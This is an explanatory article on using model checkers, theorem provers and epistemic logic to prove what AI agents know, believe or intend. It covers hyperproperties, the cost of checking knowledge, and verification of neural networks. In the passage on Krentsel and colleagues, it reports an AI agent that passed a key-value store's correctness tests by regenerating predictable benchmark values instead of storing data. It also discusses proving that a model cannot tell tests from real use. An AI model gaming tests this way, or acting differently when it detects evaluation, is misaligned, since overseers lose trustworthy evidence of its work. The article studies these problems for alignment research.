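# Proving What an AI System Knows or Intends: Theorem Provers, Epistemic Logic and Alignment

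## What it takes to prove something about an AI system

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system meets its requirements. Engineers apply it to chips, network protocols and operating systems, where the requirements nearly always concern what the machine does, such as never letting two processes write to the same file at once or eventually answering every request. AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue, adds questions about whether a system is honest, what it knows and what it is trying to do. Logicians began turning statements about knowledge and belief into formulas around 1950, and once a statement is a formula, a computer can check a proof of it.

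Such proofs used to take too much work for most purposes. Verifying the seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system, took roughly twenty person-years. According to *Pre-QED* (2026), AI agents now write machine-checked proofs themselves, and because an independent program checks the result, nobody has to trust the agent. Stating the theorem now takes the most effort. *Pre-QED* treats a theorem that covers less than its readers suppose as the dominant risk once proofs take little work, and words like "knows" and "intends" make that mistake easy.

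### One claim and four objects

Someone might want to prove this claim about an AI agent that looks after a company's files: "this agent deletes a backup only when it knows the operator has approved". To do so, they have to distinguish four things.

The running system consists of the code and the machines it runs on, the network that carries approvals, and the person who sends them. Proofs can only be about mathematical objects, so someone must first write a mathematical model of the system. The model describes the possible states, such as whether an approval has arrived and whether the backup still exists, and gives rules for which state can follow which. (This is unrelated to language models, the neural networks that produce text.) A run is one complete possible history of the model. The specification is the claim rewritten as a formula: in every run, whenever the agent deletes a backup,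 "the agent knows that the operator has approved" is true. The proof derives the specification from the description of the model, using a fixed rule of logic at each step.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly the same setup for software that AI agents write. It consists of an implementation, a set of requirements, a model of the environment, and an evaluator that accepts or rejects the implementation. The model covers only the software's surroundings, whereas a model of the backup agent has to cover the agent as well. If the evaluator is a sound formal proof and the proof-checking software is correct, then the implementation meets the requirements in every execution that the model allows. Even then, the requirements may not match what people want, and the model may not match the world.

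In Krentsel and colleagues' running example, an agent was asked to speed up a key-value store, a database that keeps a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent made the store six times as fast and passed every correctness test by regenerating the benchmark's predictable values on the fly, without storing anything. The researchers admit that they had not thought to write down that a store must keep what its clients give it, and the test workload contained only values that a program could guess. A machine-checked proof would not have supplied the missing requirement or made the test values harder to guess.

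### Two ways to get from model to specification

A model checker proves properties of a system by search. In their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) describe three components: a specification language based on temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually"; an encoding of the system as a state machine; and a procedure that searches the states exhaustively.

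Suppose the model of the backup agent tracks two yes-or-no facts, "approved" and "deleted", which makes four possible states. To check that the agent never deletes without approval, the checker begins at the start state, where neither fact holds. It follows every transition that the rules permit, recording each new state, until it finds no more. If it never reaches the state "deleted but not approved", it returns "true". Otherwise, it prints the path that led there, called a counterexample, which an engineer can replay to find the bug. Clarke and colleagues remark that some people use model checking for this feature alone.

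A claim with "eventually" in it needs a different search. To check that the agent eventually deletes the backup on every path, the checker first collects the states where the deletion has already happened. It then adds every state whose successors are all in the collection, and repeats this step until the collection stops growing. The claim holds if the collection then includes the start state. With finitely many states, the search always ends, and nobody has to devise a proof.

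An interactive theorem prover, or proof assistant, is software for building proofs. The user (a person, or by now often an AI) writes the definitions of the model and the specification in the prover's formal language and states the theorem. The user then gives commands that break the goal into smaller goals, for example by splitting into cases, applying an earlier lemma or arguing by induction. For the backup agent, a proof by induction over the length of a run must show that the start state has the property in question, and that any permitted step from a state with the property leads to another state with it. Together these cover every state of every run, even in a model with infinitely many states, such as one that allows any number of backups. But somebody has to find a property that every permitted step preserves, which verification engineers call an invariant, and it is often stronger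 than the property they wanted to prove. *Specula* (2026), a system in which AI agents write formal specifications of existing code, reports that agents find invariants especially hard to discover.

The provers that matter most here are Isabelle, which dates from 1986, Rocq, which appeared in 1989 and was long called Coq, and Lean, which appeared in 2013. They use different logics. *On using Theorem Proving for Cognitive Agent-oriented Programming* (Jensen, Hindriks and Villadsen, 2021) places Isabelle/HOL, the common form of Isabelle, in the family built on simple type theory, and Rocq and Lean in the family built on dependent type theory. All three have a small trusted kernel, the program that implements the rules of the logic and through which every proof has to pass. In Isabelle, "theorem" is a data type whose values only the kernel can create, so a bug in a search procedure outside the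 kernel may make the search fail but cannot produce a false theorem.

So it makes no difference to the result whether a professor, a search procedure or a language model wrote the proof. *Turing Agent* (2026), which uses AI agents to turn informal research mathematics into Lean, relies on this arrangement. The kernel cannot check whether the definitions are any good. If somebody defines "knows" so that every agent knows everything, the kernel will still accept the resulting theorems.

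### What "knows" means in a formula

Epistemic logic is the logic of knowledge and belief. It adds two operators to ordinary logic, K and B, where K p means "the agent knows that p" and B p means "the agent believes that p". A subscript names the agent when there are several. Logicians usually define these operators using possible-worlds semantics, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) traces to Jaakko Hintikka's work of 1962. In this semantics, an agent knows that p when p is true in every world consistent with its information.

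In the encyclopedia's example, Zoe cannot see into the yard. A minimal version has two possible worlds, one with a hen in the yard and one without. If the hen is silent, Zoe has the same evidence in both worlds. She cannot rule either out, so she does not know that there is a hen, even if there is one. If the hen clucks all the time and Zoe has good hearing, she can rule out the world without a hen, so she knows that there is one.

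The backup agent is in the same position. The operator has approved in one world and not in the other. If the agent can observe only a clock, it has the same information in both worlds, so K approved is false in both. If a message reaches the agent only in the approved world, then K approved is true there.

Belief works the same way, except that the worlds are those compatible with what the agent believes. The actual world always belongs to the set for knowledge, which is why K p implies p, but it need not belong to the set for belief, so an agent can believe something false.

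Under this definition, a careless model does more harm than usual. RWTH Aachen's lecture slides, *Quest for correctness*, give the standard warning that verification is "only as good as the model of the system", and *Specula* found that AI-written models often leave out important behaviours and admit states the real system never reaches. For a claim about outputs, an omitted behaviour can hide a bug, and a spurious state can raise a false alarm. For a claim about knowledge, an omitted behaviour can make the modelled agent "know" something the real agent does not, for example if the model leaves out the world where an attacker forges the approval message. Adding a world that could never occur can remove knowledge that the real agent has.

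### Alignment properties

An alignment property here is a claim about what a system knows, believes, intends or honestly reports, as opposed to which outputs occur. "An approval came before every deletion in last year's log" is a claim about outputs. It could be true of an agent that deletes backups at midnight whether or not they have been approved, if its operator happened to approve every deletion beforehand. The claim that the agent deleted only when it knew of the approval would still be false, because the agent would have had the same information at midnight if the operator had refused.

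An AI system's safety depends on both its goals and its beliefs. Levine (2026) illustrates this in *Math for AI Safety* with a delivery drone, which can carry a pizza or a bomb depending on its goal. Even with a friendly goal, the drone will set the pizza down in traffic if its map mislabels a highway as the delivery address.

Honesty is the alignment property most easily confused with a property of outputs, because people often test it by marking answers right or wrong. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define an honest system as one that accurately reports its beliefs. Their example is an AI that receives temperature, rainfall and wind measurements and answers questions about the weather. Its developers can check an answer about temperature against the same measurements. They have no measurement of sunshine, so they cannot check an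 answer about that directly, and the AI may be better than they are at inferring it. Whether its answer is honest depends on whether it is the AI's own best guess, not on whether it is correct. A definition of honesty therefore needs a definition of belief, and Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems may not have beliefs that anyone can interpret.

### Ascribed, programmed and learned states

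A machine's "belief" can mean three different things: information that an observer ascribes to the machine's state, a data structure that a programmer labelled "beliefs", or the unlabelled content of a trained network. Proving something about one kind of belief does not prove it about the others. Each result from here on therefore has a label for the kind of belief it concerns: ascribed, programmed or learned.

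The classic example of an ascribed state is the thermostat in McCarthy (1979), *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*. McCarthy ascribes to it three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no belief about whether the heat is on. He also doesn't credit the thermostat with understanding the concept "too cold", since the structure of the sentence "the room is too cold" belongs to our language, not the thermostat's. McCarthy concedes that nobody needs beliefs to understand a thermostat and that the example is partly a provocation, but he argues that ascribing beliefs can be the briefest way to express what people know about a machine's state and can help them repair it.

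He also says that the beliefs in a good ascription should be fairly consistent, change sensibly as new information comes in, make the behaviour look reasonable given the goals, and be no more numerous than necessary, which rules out ascribing beliefs to stones. These conditions do not guarantee a unique answer, though McCarthy expects serious rivals to be as rare as two good solutions to a long cryptogram. An ascription can also depend on the machine's surroundings. "It wants the room to be OK" is a fair summary of a thermostat wired to a heater, but Levine points out that the same thermostat wired to an air conditioner will keep chilling the room it was built to warm.

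Knowledge under the possible-worlds definition is ascribed in this sense, because it depends on what the agent's state rules out and not on how the agent stores the information.

The beliefs of an agent written in GOAL, the programming language that Jensen and colleagues work with, are an example of a programmed state. Each GOAL agent has a belief base and a goal base, which are sets of logical formulas. "The agent believes p" means that p follows from the formulas in the belief base. If the backup agent's belief base contains "the operator has approved" and "if the operator has approved, deletion is allowed", then the agent believes that deletion is allowed, although no entry says so. This definition is exact and very convenient for a theorem prover. But a theorem about the agent's beliefs is a theorem about a data structure, and it would be just as true if the programmer had given the belief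 base another name. If a faulty start-up script writes "the operator has approved" into the belief base every morning, the agent will believe it even on days when the operator has not approved.

McCarthy saw that the beliefs ascribed to a program could differ from the sentences programmed into it. If a program had sentences explicitly built in, he hoped his conditions for ascribing beliefs would pick out those sentences, and he wrote that it would be somewhat embarrassing if an entirely different set satisfied the conditions equally well.

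A language model has no belief base to query, only a very large set of numbers produced by training, none of them labeled with what it represents. To find out what the network represents, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict some fact from the network's internal activations. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, did this with gpt-oss-20b, a language model that had to fetch a key and get through a locked door in a small grid drawn in text. Before the model began to reason, probes could tell with 100% accuracy whether it held the key, in situations they had not seen in training. They identified the model's exact position only 34.8% of the time, but came within one cell of it 95.5% of the time.

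So the information was there, at least roughly, but it is less clear whether it counts as belief. A successful probe shows that information is available but leaves open whether the network uses it. In three failures that Okcu and colleagues examined closely, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and walked into the wall anyway. Editing the activations the probes had read gave only limited control over what the model did next.

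A further complication is that a language model's reports and behaviour can depend on different parts of its input. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) distinguishes a state identified by the model's reports from one identified by its later behaviour and revisions. In smaller language models, stating a rate outright affected only the reports, while showing a record of outcomes affected only the behaviour. The two were closer together in larger models. More encouragingly still, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that a hidden belief inferred from a model's answers to many different prompts helps predict the decisions of highly capable models.

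That last finding is about a trained network, but the belief is ascribed, meaning it is inferred from outside. The label describes the claim rather than the machine, so all three labels can apply to a single agent. An agent built on a language model might keep a file of notes headed "beliefs" (programmed), hold something in its activations (learned), and be in a state that rules out the operator's refusal (ascribed), and the three could conflict. Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt that illustrates ascription. If an agent does well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment, and an observer knows what it is scored on, then under some technical conditions the observer can use the agent's choices alone to work out an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that matter to its score. The theorem does not establish how the agent represents that model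 internally, or whether it does so at all.

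## Why model checking falls short for claims about knowledge and goals

Engineers can judge most of the specifications they give a model checker one run at a time. For example, "The agent never deletes a backup without approval" is true of a system exactly when it is true of every run. They can't judge "The agent knows whether the operator has approved" this way, because what an agent knows in one run depends on which other runs are possible.

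### Knowledge is not a property of single runs

The earlier backup agent, which can see only a clock, could be in either of two runs. In run A the operator approves the deletion at noon, and in run B the operator refuses. At midnight the agent's local state, meaning everything available to it at that moment, is "00:00" in both runs.

Suppose a system's only possible run is A. Every run that fits the agent's local state at midnight then contains an approval, so by the possible-worlds definition the agent knows that the operator has approved. The agent sees only a clock, but the time is all it needs because the operator always approves at noon in this system. If the only possible run is B, the agent knows that the operator has not approved. If both runs are possible, it does not know whether the operator has approved, since "00:00" fits both.

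*The Hierarchy of Hyperlogics* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2020) defines a trace property as a set of runs, also called traces. A system has the property if all its runs belong to the set. Suppose "the agent knows at midnight whether the operator has approved" were a trace property. Its set would have to contain run A, because the system with only A satisfies the claim, and run B for the same reason. The system with both runs would then satisfy the claim too, but it doesn't, so no set of runs captures the claim.

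An auditor who finds an unapproved deletion in the complete log of one run can refute the claim that the agent deletes only when it knows of an approval. But no log can confirm the claim, because a log does not contain the runs that could have happened instead.

Coenen and colleagues use "hyperproperty" to mean a set of sets of runs. Each set of runs is an acceptable system, so a hyperproperty can accept a system with only run A and a system with only run B but reject one with both. The term comes from computer security, where a typical requirement is that secret inputs don't affect what outsiders see. Checking this also requires comparing runs. Finkbeiner, Rabe and Sánchez (2013) note that epistemic logics define hyperproperties, because their semantics relates several possible worlds.

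Goals divide in a similar way. A goal that a programmer wrote into a goal base is part of the agent's state, so "the agent never drops the goal of keeping one backup" is an ordinary trace property. Model checkers exist for agent programs of this type. An ascribed goal is harder to check, because it depends on what the agent would do in circumstances that may never arise.

### Making a design more specific can break a proof of ignorance

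Engineers usually start with a loose design that permits many runs and then make choices that rule some of them out, a process called refinement. Refinement preserves trace properties, because if every run of the original design is acceptable, so is every run that remains.

A claim that an agent doesn't know something may become false when the system is refined. An agent fails to know p only if p is false in some run that looks the same to it, and refinement can remove such runs. If someone changes the clock example so that the operator never refuses, the agent goes from not knowing whether there was an approval to knowing that there was one, even though the agent itself hasn't changed.

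*Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) gives a small program whose design hides a secret that a compiled version can reveal. The program has a secret value h, say 0 or 1, and a public output l. The design allows the program to copy h into l, set l to 0, or set l to 1. An observer who sees that l is 0 can't be certain of the secret, because h could be 0, or h could be 1 and the program set l to 0. If a compiler always chooses to copy h into l, the design still permits every resulting run, but an observer can now read h from l.

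When AI developers say a model cannot tell a test from real use, they are making a claim about the model's ignorance. A design might let tests run on any server, and a team might implement it by running every test on a server named "staging" that real users never reach. The design allows this, but the model can now recognise a test from the server's name, so the team would have to prove the model's ignorance again for the implementation.

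A stricter requirement, observational determinism, avoids the problem. It requires any two runs that start with the same public inputs to produce the same public outputs, and Clarkson and colleagues express it as a formula. Because it applies to every pair of runs, removing runs cannot create a violation. But the program above violates it even in its original form, because the output varies while the public input stays the same.

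Refinement preserves a positive claim of knowledge, K p, as long as p is a plain fact, such as "the operator has approved", and not itself a claim about what somebody doesn't know. K p means that p is true in all the runs that look the same to the agent, so removing some of those runs cannot make K p false in the ones that remain.

### Logics that compare runs

Linear temporal logic (LTL), the most common language for model checking, describes one run at a time. The richer logic CTL\* has operators for "on all paths" and "on some path", but Clarkson and colleagues show why it can't compare runs either. When a CTL\* formula uses "on all paths" twice, the second path replaces the first, and the rest of the formula can describe only the second.

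Their logic HyperLTL solves this by giving each run a name. It can express the claim that the backup agent deletes only when it knows of an approval:

∀r ∀s: (deletes(r) → approved(s)) W differ(r, s)

Here r and s range over all runs, deletes(r) means the agent is deleting the backup in r at the current moment, and differ(r, s) means its current observations in r and s differ. "A W B" means A stays true until B becomes true, or forever if B never does. So as long as two runs have looked the same to the agent, it deletes the backup in one only if the operator has approved in the other. If the agent remembers everything it has observed and can count the steps, this means it deletes the backup only when it knows the operator has approved.

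An ordinary model checker can test this formula using self-composition, which means building a second model whose states are pairs of states from the first. One run of the new model is then two runs of the old one. A model with four states gives sixteen pairs, and the checker searches those for a forbidden pair. Clarkson and colleagues show that for formulas like this, with only "for all" in front, the memory needed grows with the logarithm of the number of states.

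Secrecy requirements often take the form "for all runs there is a run", because an observer stays uncertain only if an alternative run exists. Requirements of this form take more computation to check. For two standard ones, the memory needed grows polynomially with the number of states, and each further switch between "for all" and "there is" can increase it exponentially. A 2014 prototype by Clarkson and colleagues verified three security policies on models of up to ten states, in about ten seconds or less. It did not scale to models with up to a thousand states, though they expected better search methods to help.

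HyperCTL\*, from the same paper, also allows quantifiers in the middle of a formula, so a formula can describe a run up to some point and then relate the different ways the run could continue.

### Two theorems that seem to contradict each other

HyperLTL and epistemic logic both compare runs, HyperLTL by naming them and epistemic logic through K. Published results appear to conflict on whether one can replace the other. Clarkson and colleagues prove that HyperLTL subsumes LTL with K added, so for every formula of the epistemic logic, some HyperLTL formula is true of exactly the same systems. In *Unifying Hyper and Epistemic Temporal Logics*, Bozzelli, Maubert and Pinchinat (2014) prove that the two are incomparable, meaning that each can express something the other can't. Their result holds even for finite systems, and even when HyperLTL is extended to HyperCTL\*.

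The cause is a detail about what a named run may contain, not the assumptions about the agents. Both results hold for synchronous perfect recall, where agents remember all their observations and can count the steps.

Bozzelli and colleagues use the statement "at some moment after the start, p is false in every run at once". Epistemic logic can express it with an agent that sees only the passing of steps. At step 7, for example, such an agent knows that p is false exactly when p is false at step 7 in every run. The statement then becomes "eventually, after the start, this agent knows that p is false". A HyperLTL formula must name its runs before it can refer to moments, so nothing makes the moment the same for all of them. A HyperCTL\* formula can name runs later, but only runs that branch off from the current run. To prove that HyperCTL\* cannot express the statement, Bozzelli and colleagues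 construct two finite systems for every number n above 1. The epistemic formula is true of one and false of the other, while every HyperCTL\* formula shorter than n has the same truth value in both.

Clarkson and colleagues avoid this difficulty by letting formulas mention propositions that do not occur in the system. A year earlier, Finkbeiner and colleagues had explicitly stated the assumption that such propositions are unrestricted, so a named run may carry any pattern of values for them. A formula can therefore use one as a marker, for example to express "there is a run whose marker m is true at exactly one moment after the start, and in every run p is false at that moment". The first run only carries the marker. The general translation in the proof uses two markers, one for the moments when the agent must have the knowledge and one for how long two runs must look the same.

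So both theorems are correct:

- If named runs may carry free markers, HyperLTL can express everything that LTL with K can express under synchronous perfect recall.
- If named runs carry only the system's own propositions, neither HyperLTL nor HyperCTL\* can express everything that LTL with K can, and LTL with K cannot express everything that HyperLTL can.

Bozzelli and colleagues mention the looser reading in a remark and agree that the translation works there. The other half of their result, which doesn't depend on markers, uses a formula that is true of two runs when p holds in the first up to some moment, fails in the second at that moment, and has the same value in both from then on. K cannot express this because it compares runs only by what an agent has observed so far and then evaluates the rest of the formula in one run at a time. With free markers, HyperLTL is therefore strictly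 the stronger logic.

Later work makes the markers visible. Coenen and colleagues discuss HyperQPTL, which has a separate quantifier for them. Bozzelli and colleagues instead extend HyperCTL\* with operators that refer to the past and a quantifier over all runs from the start. The extended logic covers both HyperCTL\* and the epistemic logic, and model checking for it is still decidable.

### What checkers for knowledge can do

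Some model checkers have K built in. The best known is MCMAS, developed at Imperial College London for multi-agent systems. There, an agent's knowledge depends on its current local state, so anything the agent is supposed to remember has to be a variable in that state. With finitely many local states, checking K takes only a little more work than checking an ordinary fact. The checker finds all the reachable states and marks those where p is true in every reachable state that looks the same to the agent. MCMAS does this symbolically, using data structures that represent large sets of states without listing them. Huang and van der Meyden's *Symbolic Model Checking Algorithms for Temporal-Epistemic Logic* gives symbolic algorithms for several other accounts of what agents remember, including perfect recall.

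Another approach avoids searching the states. In *Program Semantics and a Verification Technique for Knowledge-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues (2022) translate claims about knowledge into ordinary logic and pass them to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. "The agent knows that p" becomes "for all values of the variables the agent cannot see, if those values are possible, then p", and the solver looks for a counterexample to the translated claim.

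They tested it on the dining cryptographers, a standard puzzle about anonymity. Either one of a group of cryptographers or their employer has paid for dinner. The cryptographers want to find out whether one of them paid, without learning who. Each pair of neighbours tosses a coin that only they can see. Each cryptographer then announces the exclusive or of three yes-or-no values: the two coins they can see and whether they paid. The exclusive or is "yes" when an odd number of the values are "yes". Taking the exclusive or of all the announcements reveals whether a cryptographer paid.

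With 200 cryptographers there are more than 10^62 combinations of payer and coins, yet the solver took only 1.27 seconds to verify that a given cryptographer ends up knowing that the combined announcement is correct. It was much harder to verify the anonymity claim, which is that a cryptographer who didn't pay either knows that none of them paid or doesn't know who did. Verifying this took 0.05 seconds for 10 cryptographers and 31 seconds for 50, and exceeded the ten-minute limit for 100.

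These agents have perfect recall, which usually makes checking take a lot of computation. This is less of a problem here partly because the programming language has no loops, so every program finishes after a fixed number of steps and the agents have a limited amount to remember.

### The cost of memory

Systems that run indefinitely are harder to model-check. *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time* describes an agent with perfect recall as one whose local state encodes everything that has happened so far from its point of view. Because this history keeps growing, the agent generally needs an unlimited number of local states, even if the system around it has only ten states.

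A checker can store the set of states the agent considers possible instead of the histories. Ten states have 1,023 non-empty subsets, which is manageable. If the formula is about what one agent knows about another's knowledge, the checker may need sets of such sets, of which there are about 2^1023. Each further level of nesting can add another exponential.

In *Model Checking Knowledge and Time in Systems with Perfect Recall*, van der Meyden and Shilov (1999) determined the limits of model checking for finite systems whose agents remember everything and share a clock. Their results depend on two operators, "until" and common knowledge. Logicians use "until" to define "always" and "eventually". A statement p is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows p, everyone knows that everyone knows p, and so on without end.

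| The formula may use | Model checking under synchronous perfect recall |
|---|---|
| Knowledge and common knowledge, but not "until" | PSPACE-complete: memory grows polynomially, as for ordinary LTL |
| Knowledge and "until", but not common knowledge | Decidable but non-elementary: no fixed number of stacked exponentials bounds the cost for all formulas |
| Knowledge, common knowledge and "until" | Undecidable: no algorithm gives the right answer in every case |

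Without "until", a formula can describe only a fixed number of steps ahead, so the lowest-complexity row excludes any claim that something is always true. Shilov, Garanina and Choe report that the middle row's result also holds for branching time, where model checking is decidable with a non-elementary lower bound.

Common knowledge causes undecidability because checking it requires following chains of runs. To check whether p is common knowledge between the backup agent and the operator, a checker has to consider every run that looks the same to the agent as the actual one, then every run that looks the same to the operator as one of those, and so on. Each run can contain an arbitrarily long history, and a chain of runs can encode the successive steps of any computation. *Model checking an Epistemic μ-calculus with Synchronous and Perfect Recall Semantics* (Bozianu, Dima and Enea, 2013)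 identifies a large decidable class of formulas in a more expressive logic by restricting the formulas so that none contains a hidden form of common knowledge.

Probability creates similar problems. A developer might want to verify that the agent deletes only if, given what it has seen, the probability of an approval is at least 99%. *Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic* (van der Meyden and Patra, 2015) shows that mild generalisations of the known decidable cases are undecidable. With perfect recall, the problem becomes undecidable when operators that look a limited distance into the future are replaced by operators with no limit.

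These are worst cases, and many useful claims are easier to check. Polynomial memory suffices if the system has only one agent, even with perfect recall and "until". It also suffices if the checker limits every agent to its most recent observations, although K then describes what an agent with that shorter memory would know. The claim about the backup agent concerns one agent's knowledge of one plain fact, so a checker can handle it on any reasonably small finite model.

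### Every size and every environment

The results for the dining cryptographers cover tables of 10, 50, 100 and 200, but not, for example, 201. A person can cover all sizes at once by noticing that each coin enters exactly two announcements, so the coins cancel out when all the announcements are combined and only the payments are left. For some families of protocols, checking up to a certain size is known to settle every larger size, but no algorithm does this for all protocols.

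Unbounded data raises the same issue when a program can loop or keep creating records, because no fixed number of steps covers everything it might do. A variable with infinitely many possible values isn't a problem in itself, since an SMT solver can reason about all the integers at once.

Developers may also want a guarantee that holds wherever a customer installs the agent, but a model checker needs one particular model of the environment. The usual solution is a model in which the environment can do anything at each step. A real environment allows only some of that model's runs, so if the model has no bad runs, the real environment has none either.

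Checking an agent in an unrestricted environment also works for claims of positive knowledge, because whatever the agent knows there it still knows when runs are removed. But the check may show that the agent knows little. An environment that can do anything can forge approval messages, so the agent never knows that the operator has approved. The method fails for claims of ignorance, because an agent that cannot recognise a test in an unrestricted environment may easily recognise one at a company where every test has the same file names. Proving ignorance in all environments means considering each one as a separate system, and there are infinitely many.

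Some claims are about what an agent can achieve whatever the other agents do. *A Temporal Logic for Strategic Hyperproperties* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2021) introduces HyperATL\* for such claims. In one of its examples, a scheduler passes each input to one of two subprograms, one of which leaks information if the input is odd and the other if it is even. For every sequence of inputs, some schedule avoids the leak, so the system satisfies a standard HyperLTL security requirement. But to follow that schedule, a real scheduler would have to know the next input before it arrives. HyperATL\* can require a strategy that depends only on what has happened so far. Model checking for HyperATL\* is decidable, but it applies only to one finite game with a fixed set of players.

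### What the agent would have done

Suppose the agent deleted the backup after the operator approved, and someone asks whether it would have done so if the operator had refused. To answer, a checker has to examine a run in which the operator refuses, and the model may contain thousands of them. In some, the operator also disconnects the disk, and in others, a second operator approves.

K avoids this problem because its definition specifies which other runs matter, namely all those that have looked the same to the agent. A counterfactual needs a different rule for what to change and what to keep fixed, and a list of states and transitions doesn't contain one.

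Some security requirements show what such a rule can look like. Clarkson and colleagues describe noninterference as the requirement that public users see what they would have seen if nobody had submitted any secret inputs. For a deterministic program, the alternative run is the one with the same public inputs and no secret ones. If the program makes random or unspecified choices, several runs fit that description, and whoever writes the formula has to say whether one matching run is enough. A model checker can then test the formula like any other. For an AI agent's goals and intentions, people disagree about the rule itself, so anyone who defines intention using counterfactuals has to supply one.

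### Trained networks

A trained network with memory carries a list of numbers, called its hidden state, from each step to the next. Those numbers can take a practically unlimited range of values, so no one can write a table of the network's states and transitions for a model checker to search.

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) presents a way to verify neural networks without such a table. It uses networks built from straight-line pieces, which can be described exactly with linear inequalities and on/off variables. To check a claim about the next ten steps, the tool writes out the inequalities for all ten and uses a solver to check whether any allowed starting state leads to a violation. A faster method calculates only a lower and an upper bound for each number at each step, but the bounds can become too loose to be useful. In one small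 example, the bounds allow an output as high as 3 after three steps, while the exact calculation shows that the output is always 0.

Claims about a fixed number of steps are decidable. Hosseini and colleagues prove that claims without a time limit are undecidable in general. So for those claims, the tool searches for an invariant or for a loop that violates the claim, and it sometimes returns "unknown".

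They tested networks with one or two recurrent layers of 8 to 32 units each on simple control tasks:

- **Balancing a pole on a cart, with no time limit.** The tool proved that a network with two layers of 16 units keeps the pole within the chosen angles forever, in about 5 to 12 seconds per angle. For a single layer of 32 units, one check took 41 seconds, another took about two hours, and two ran past the limit of 10,000 seconds.
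- **Swinging a pendulum upright eventually.** Checks of a single layer of 20 units took between 2,156 and 6,903 seconds. With two layers of 10 units, three of the four checks ran out of time.
- **Landing a spacecraft.** Checking the craft's angle ten steps ahead took between 396 and 553 seconds for two layers of 32 units. The best earlier method took between 1,392 and 2,241 seconds.

In a task with two or four agents, each with two layers of 8 units, verification time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. The proofs also apply to simplified physics, because the researchers had to replace the environments' curved functions with straight-line approximations.

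The spacecraft network has a few thousand weights, while the language model gpt-oss-20b has about 20 billion. Size is only part of the problem. The formulas that Hosseini and colleagues verify describe what happens in the environment in each run, such as the angle of the pole, and they include no operator for knowledge. The researchers note that it would be trivial to let formulas mention the hidden state as well. A formula could then specify that the seventh number in the hidden state stays below 0.3, but someone would still have to show that this has anything to do with what the network knows.

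### What a theorem prover changes

In an interactive theorem prover, the definition of K can refer to the set of all runs without listing them, even if there are infinitely many. A user can state that the dining cryptographers' protocol works for every number of cryptographers and prove it with the argument about cancelling coins. Similarly, a user can express "for every environment" as an ordinary quantifier over models. The undecidability results rule out an algorithm that answers every question of a given type, but a person or an AI can still prove a particular theorem that involves common knowledge and perfect recall.

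A prover doesn't supply missing definitions. If nobody has specified which alternative run counts as "what the agent would have done", there is no theorem to prove. A prover also doesn't make a trained network easier to understand. Writing down a network's weights defines it exactly in Lean, but a proof that covers unlimited time still needs an invariant. Hosseini and colleagues' tool could compute some invariants for networks with a few dozen units. To prove a claim about what a language model knows, someone would first have to find out which of the model's billions of numbers the invariant should include.

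## Knowledge as information carried by a system's state

Network engineers often talk about what machines know. For example, they might say that a sender can discard its copy of a packet once it gets an acknowledgement, because it then knows the packet has arrived. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) pointed out that formal proofs about the same protocols avoided the word "know" and were harder to follow as a result. They defined exactly what it means for a machine to know something, starting from the fact that a machine can act only on its local information. Their framework, the runs-and-systems model, is now a standard way to define K for machines.

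### The definition

Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, builds the definition from these parts:

- A global state is a snapshot of everything at one moment. It contains each agent's local state and the state of the environment, which covers the rest, such as messages in transit.
- A run assigns a global state to each of the times 0, 1, 2 and so on.
- A system is a set of runs.
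- A point (r, t) is the moment t in the run r.

The agent has a local state s(r, t) at each point (r, t) of the system. The agent knows p at (r, t) if p is true at every point (r′, t′) where s(r′, t′) = s(r, t). The times t and t′ can differ, because an agent without a clock may not be able to tell them apart.

The modeller decides what the local state contains. Moses's rule of thumb is to include the information the agent can use to choose what to do. That might be the current state of a simple automaton or the full contents of a computer's memory. *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (Nataf, Goren and Moses, 2022) uses an agent's starting value, the time, and every event the agent has observed. For an agent built on a language model, a natural choice is the text the model can read at that moment. The weights are the same in every run of a deployed model, so they don't help the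 agent tell one run from another.

As the clock example showed, what an agent knows also depends on which other runs the system contains, and those depend on the rules the agents follow. In an example based on one of Moses's, four agents stand in a line, each holding a number, and agent 1 has to print the largest. Agent 1 holds 75 and hears "100" from agent 2. If agent 2 just reports its own number, agent 1 doesn't know the maximum, since agent 3 might hold 150. If each agent, starting from the far end, passes on the larger of its own number and the one it has just received, agent 1 knows that the maximum is 100.

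### The laws of this kind of knowledge

"Looks the same to the agent" is an equivalence relation. Every point looks the same as itself, if one point looks like another then the reverse holds too, and two points that both look like a third look like each other. K therefore obeys these laws, which logicians call S5:

- Distribution: if the agent knows p and knows that p implies q, it knows q.
- Necessitation: if p is true at every point of the system, the agent knows p everywhere.
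- Truth: if the agent knows p, then p is true.
- Positive introspection: if the agent knows p, it knows that it knows p.
- Negative introspection: if the agent doesn't know p, it knows that it doesn't.

Both introspection laws hold because the local state alone determines whether K p is true. K p therefore has the same truth value at every point with the same local state.

Negative introspection is the least plausible law for people, who are often unaware of what they don't know. Applied to machines, it is a weak claim. When the backup agent that sees only a clock "knows that it doesn't know" whether the operator has approved, this means only that its ignorance follows from its local state. Distribution and necessitation together imply that the agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, a property called logical omniscience.

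### The Knowledge of Preconditions Principle

Moses uses a cash machine to show how a rule about credit becomes a rule about knowledge. A bank programs its machines to pay only customers with enough credit. Alice has plenty of money, but the machine has lost its connection to the bank, so it turns her away. If it paid her while offline, it would also pay a customer with an empty account, because it can't distinguish the two cases. To follow the bank's rule, the machine must therefore know that a customer has enough credit before it pays, even though the rule doesn't mention knowledge.

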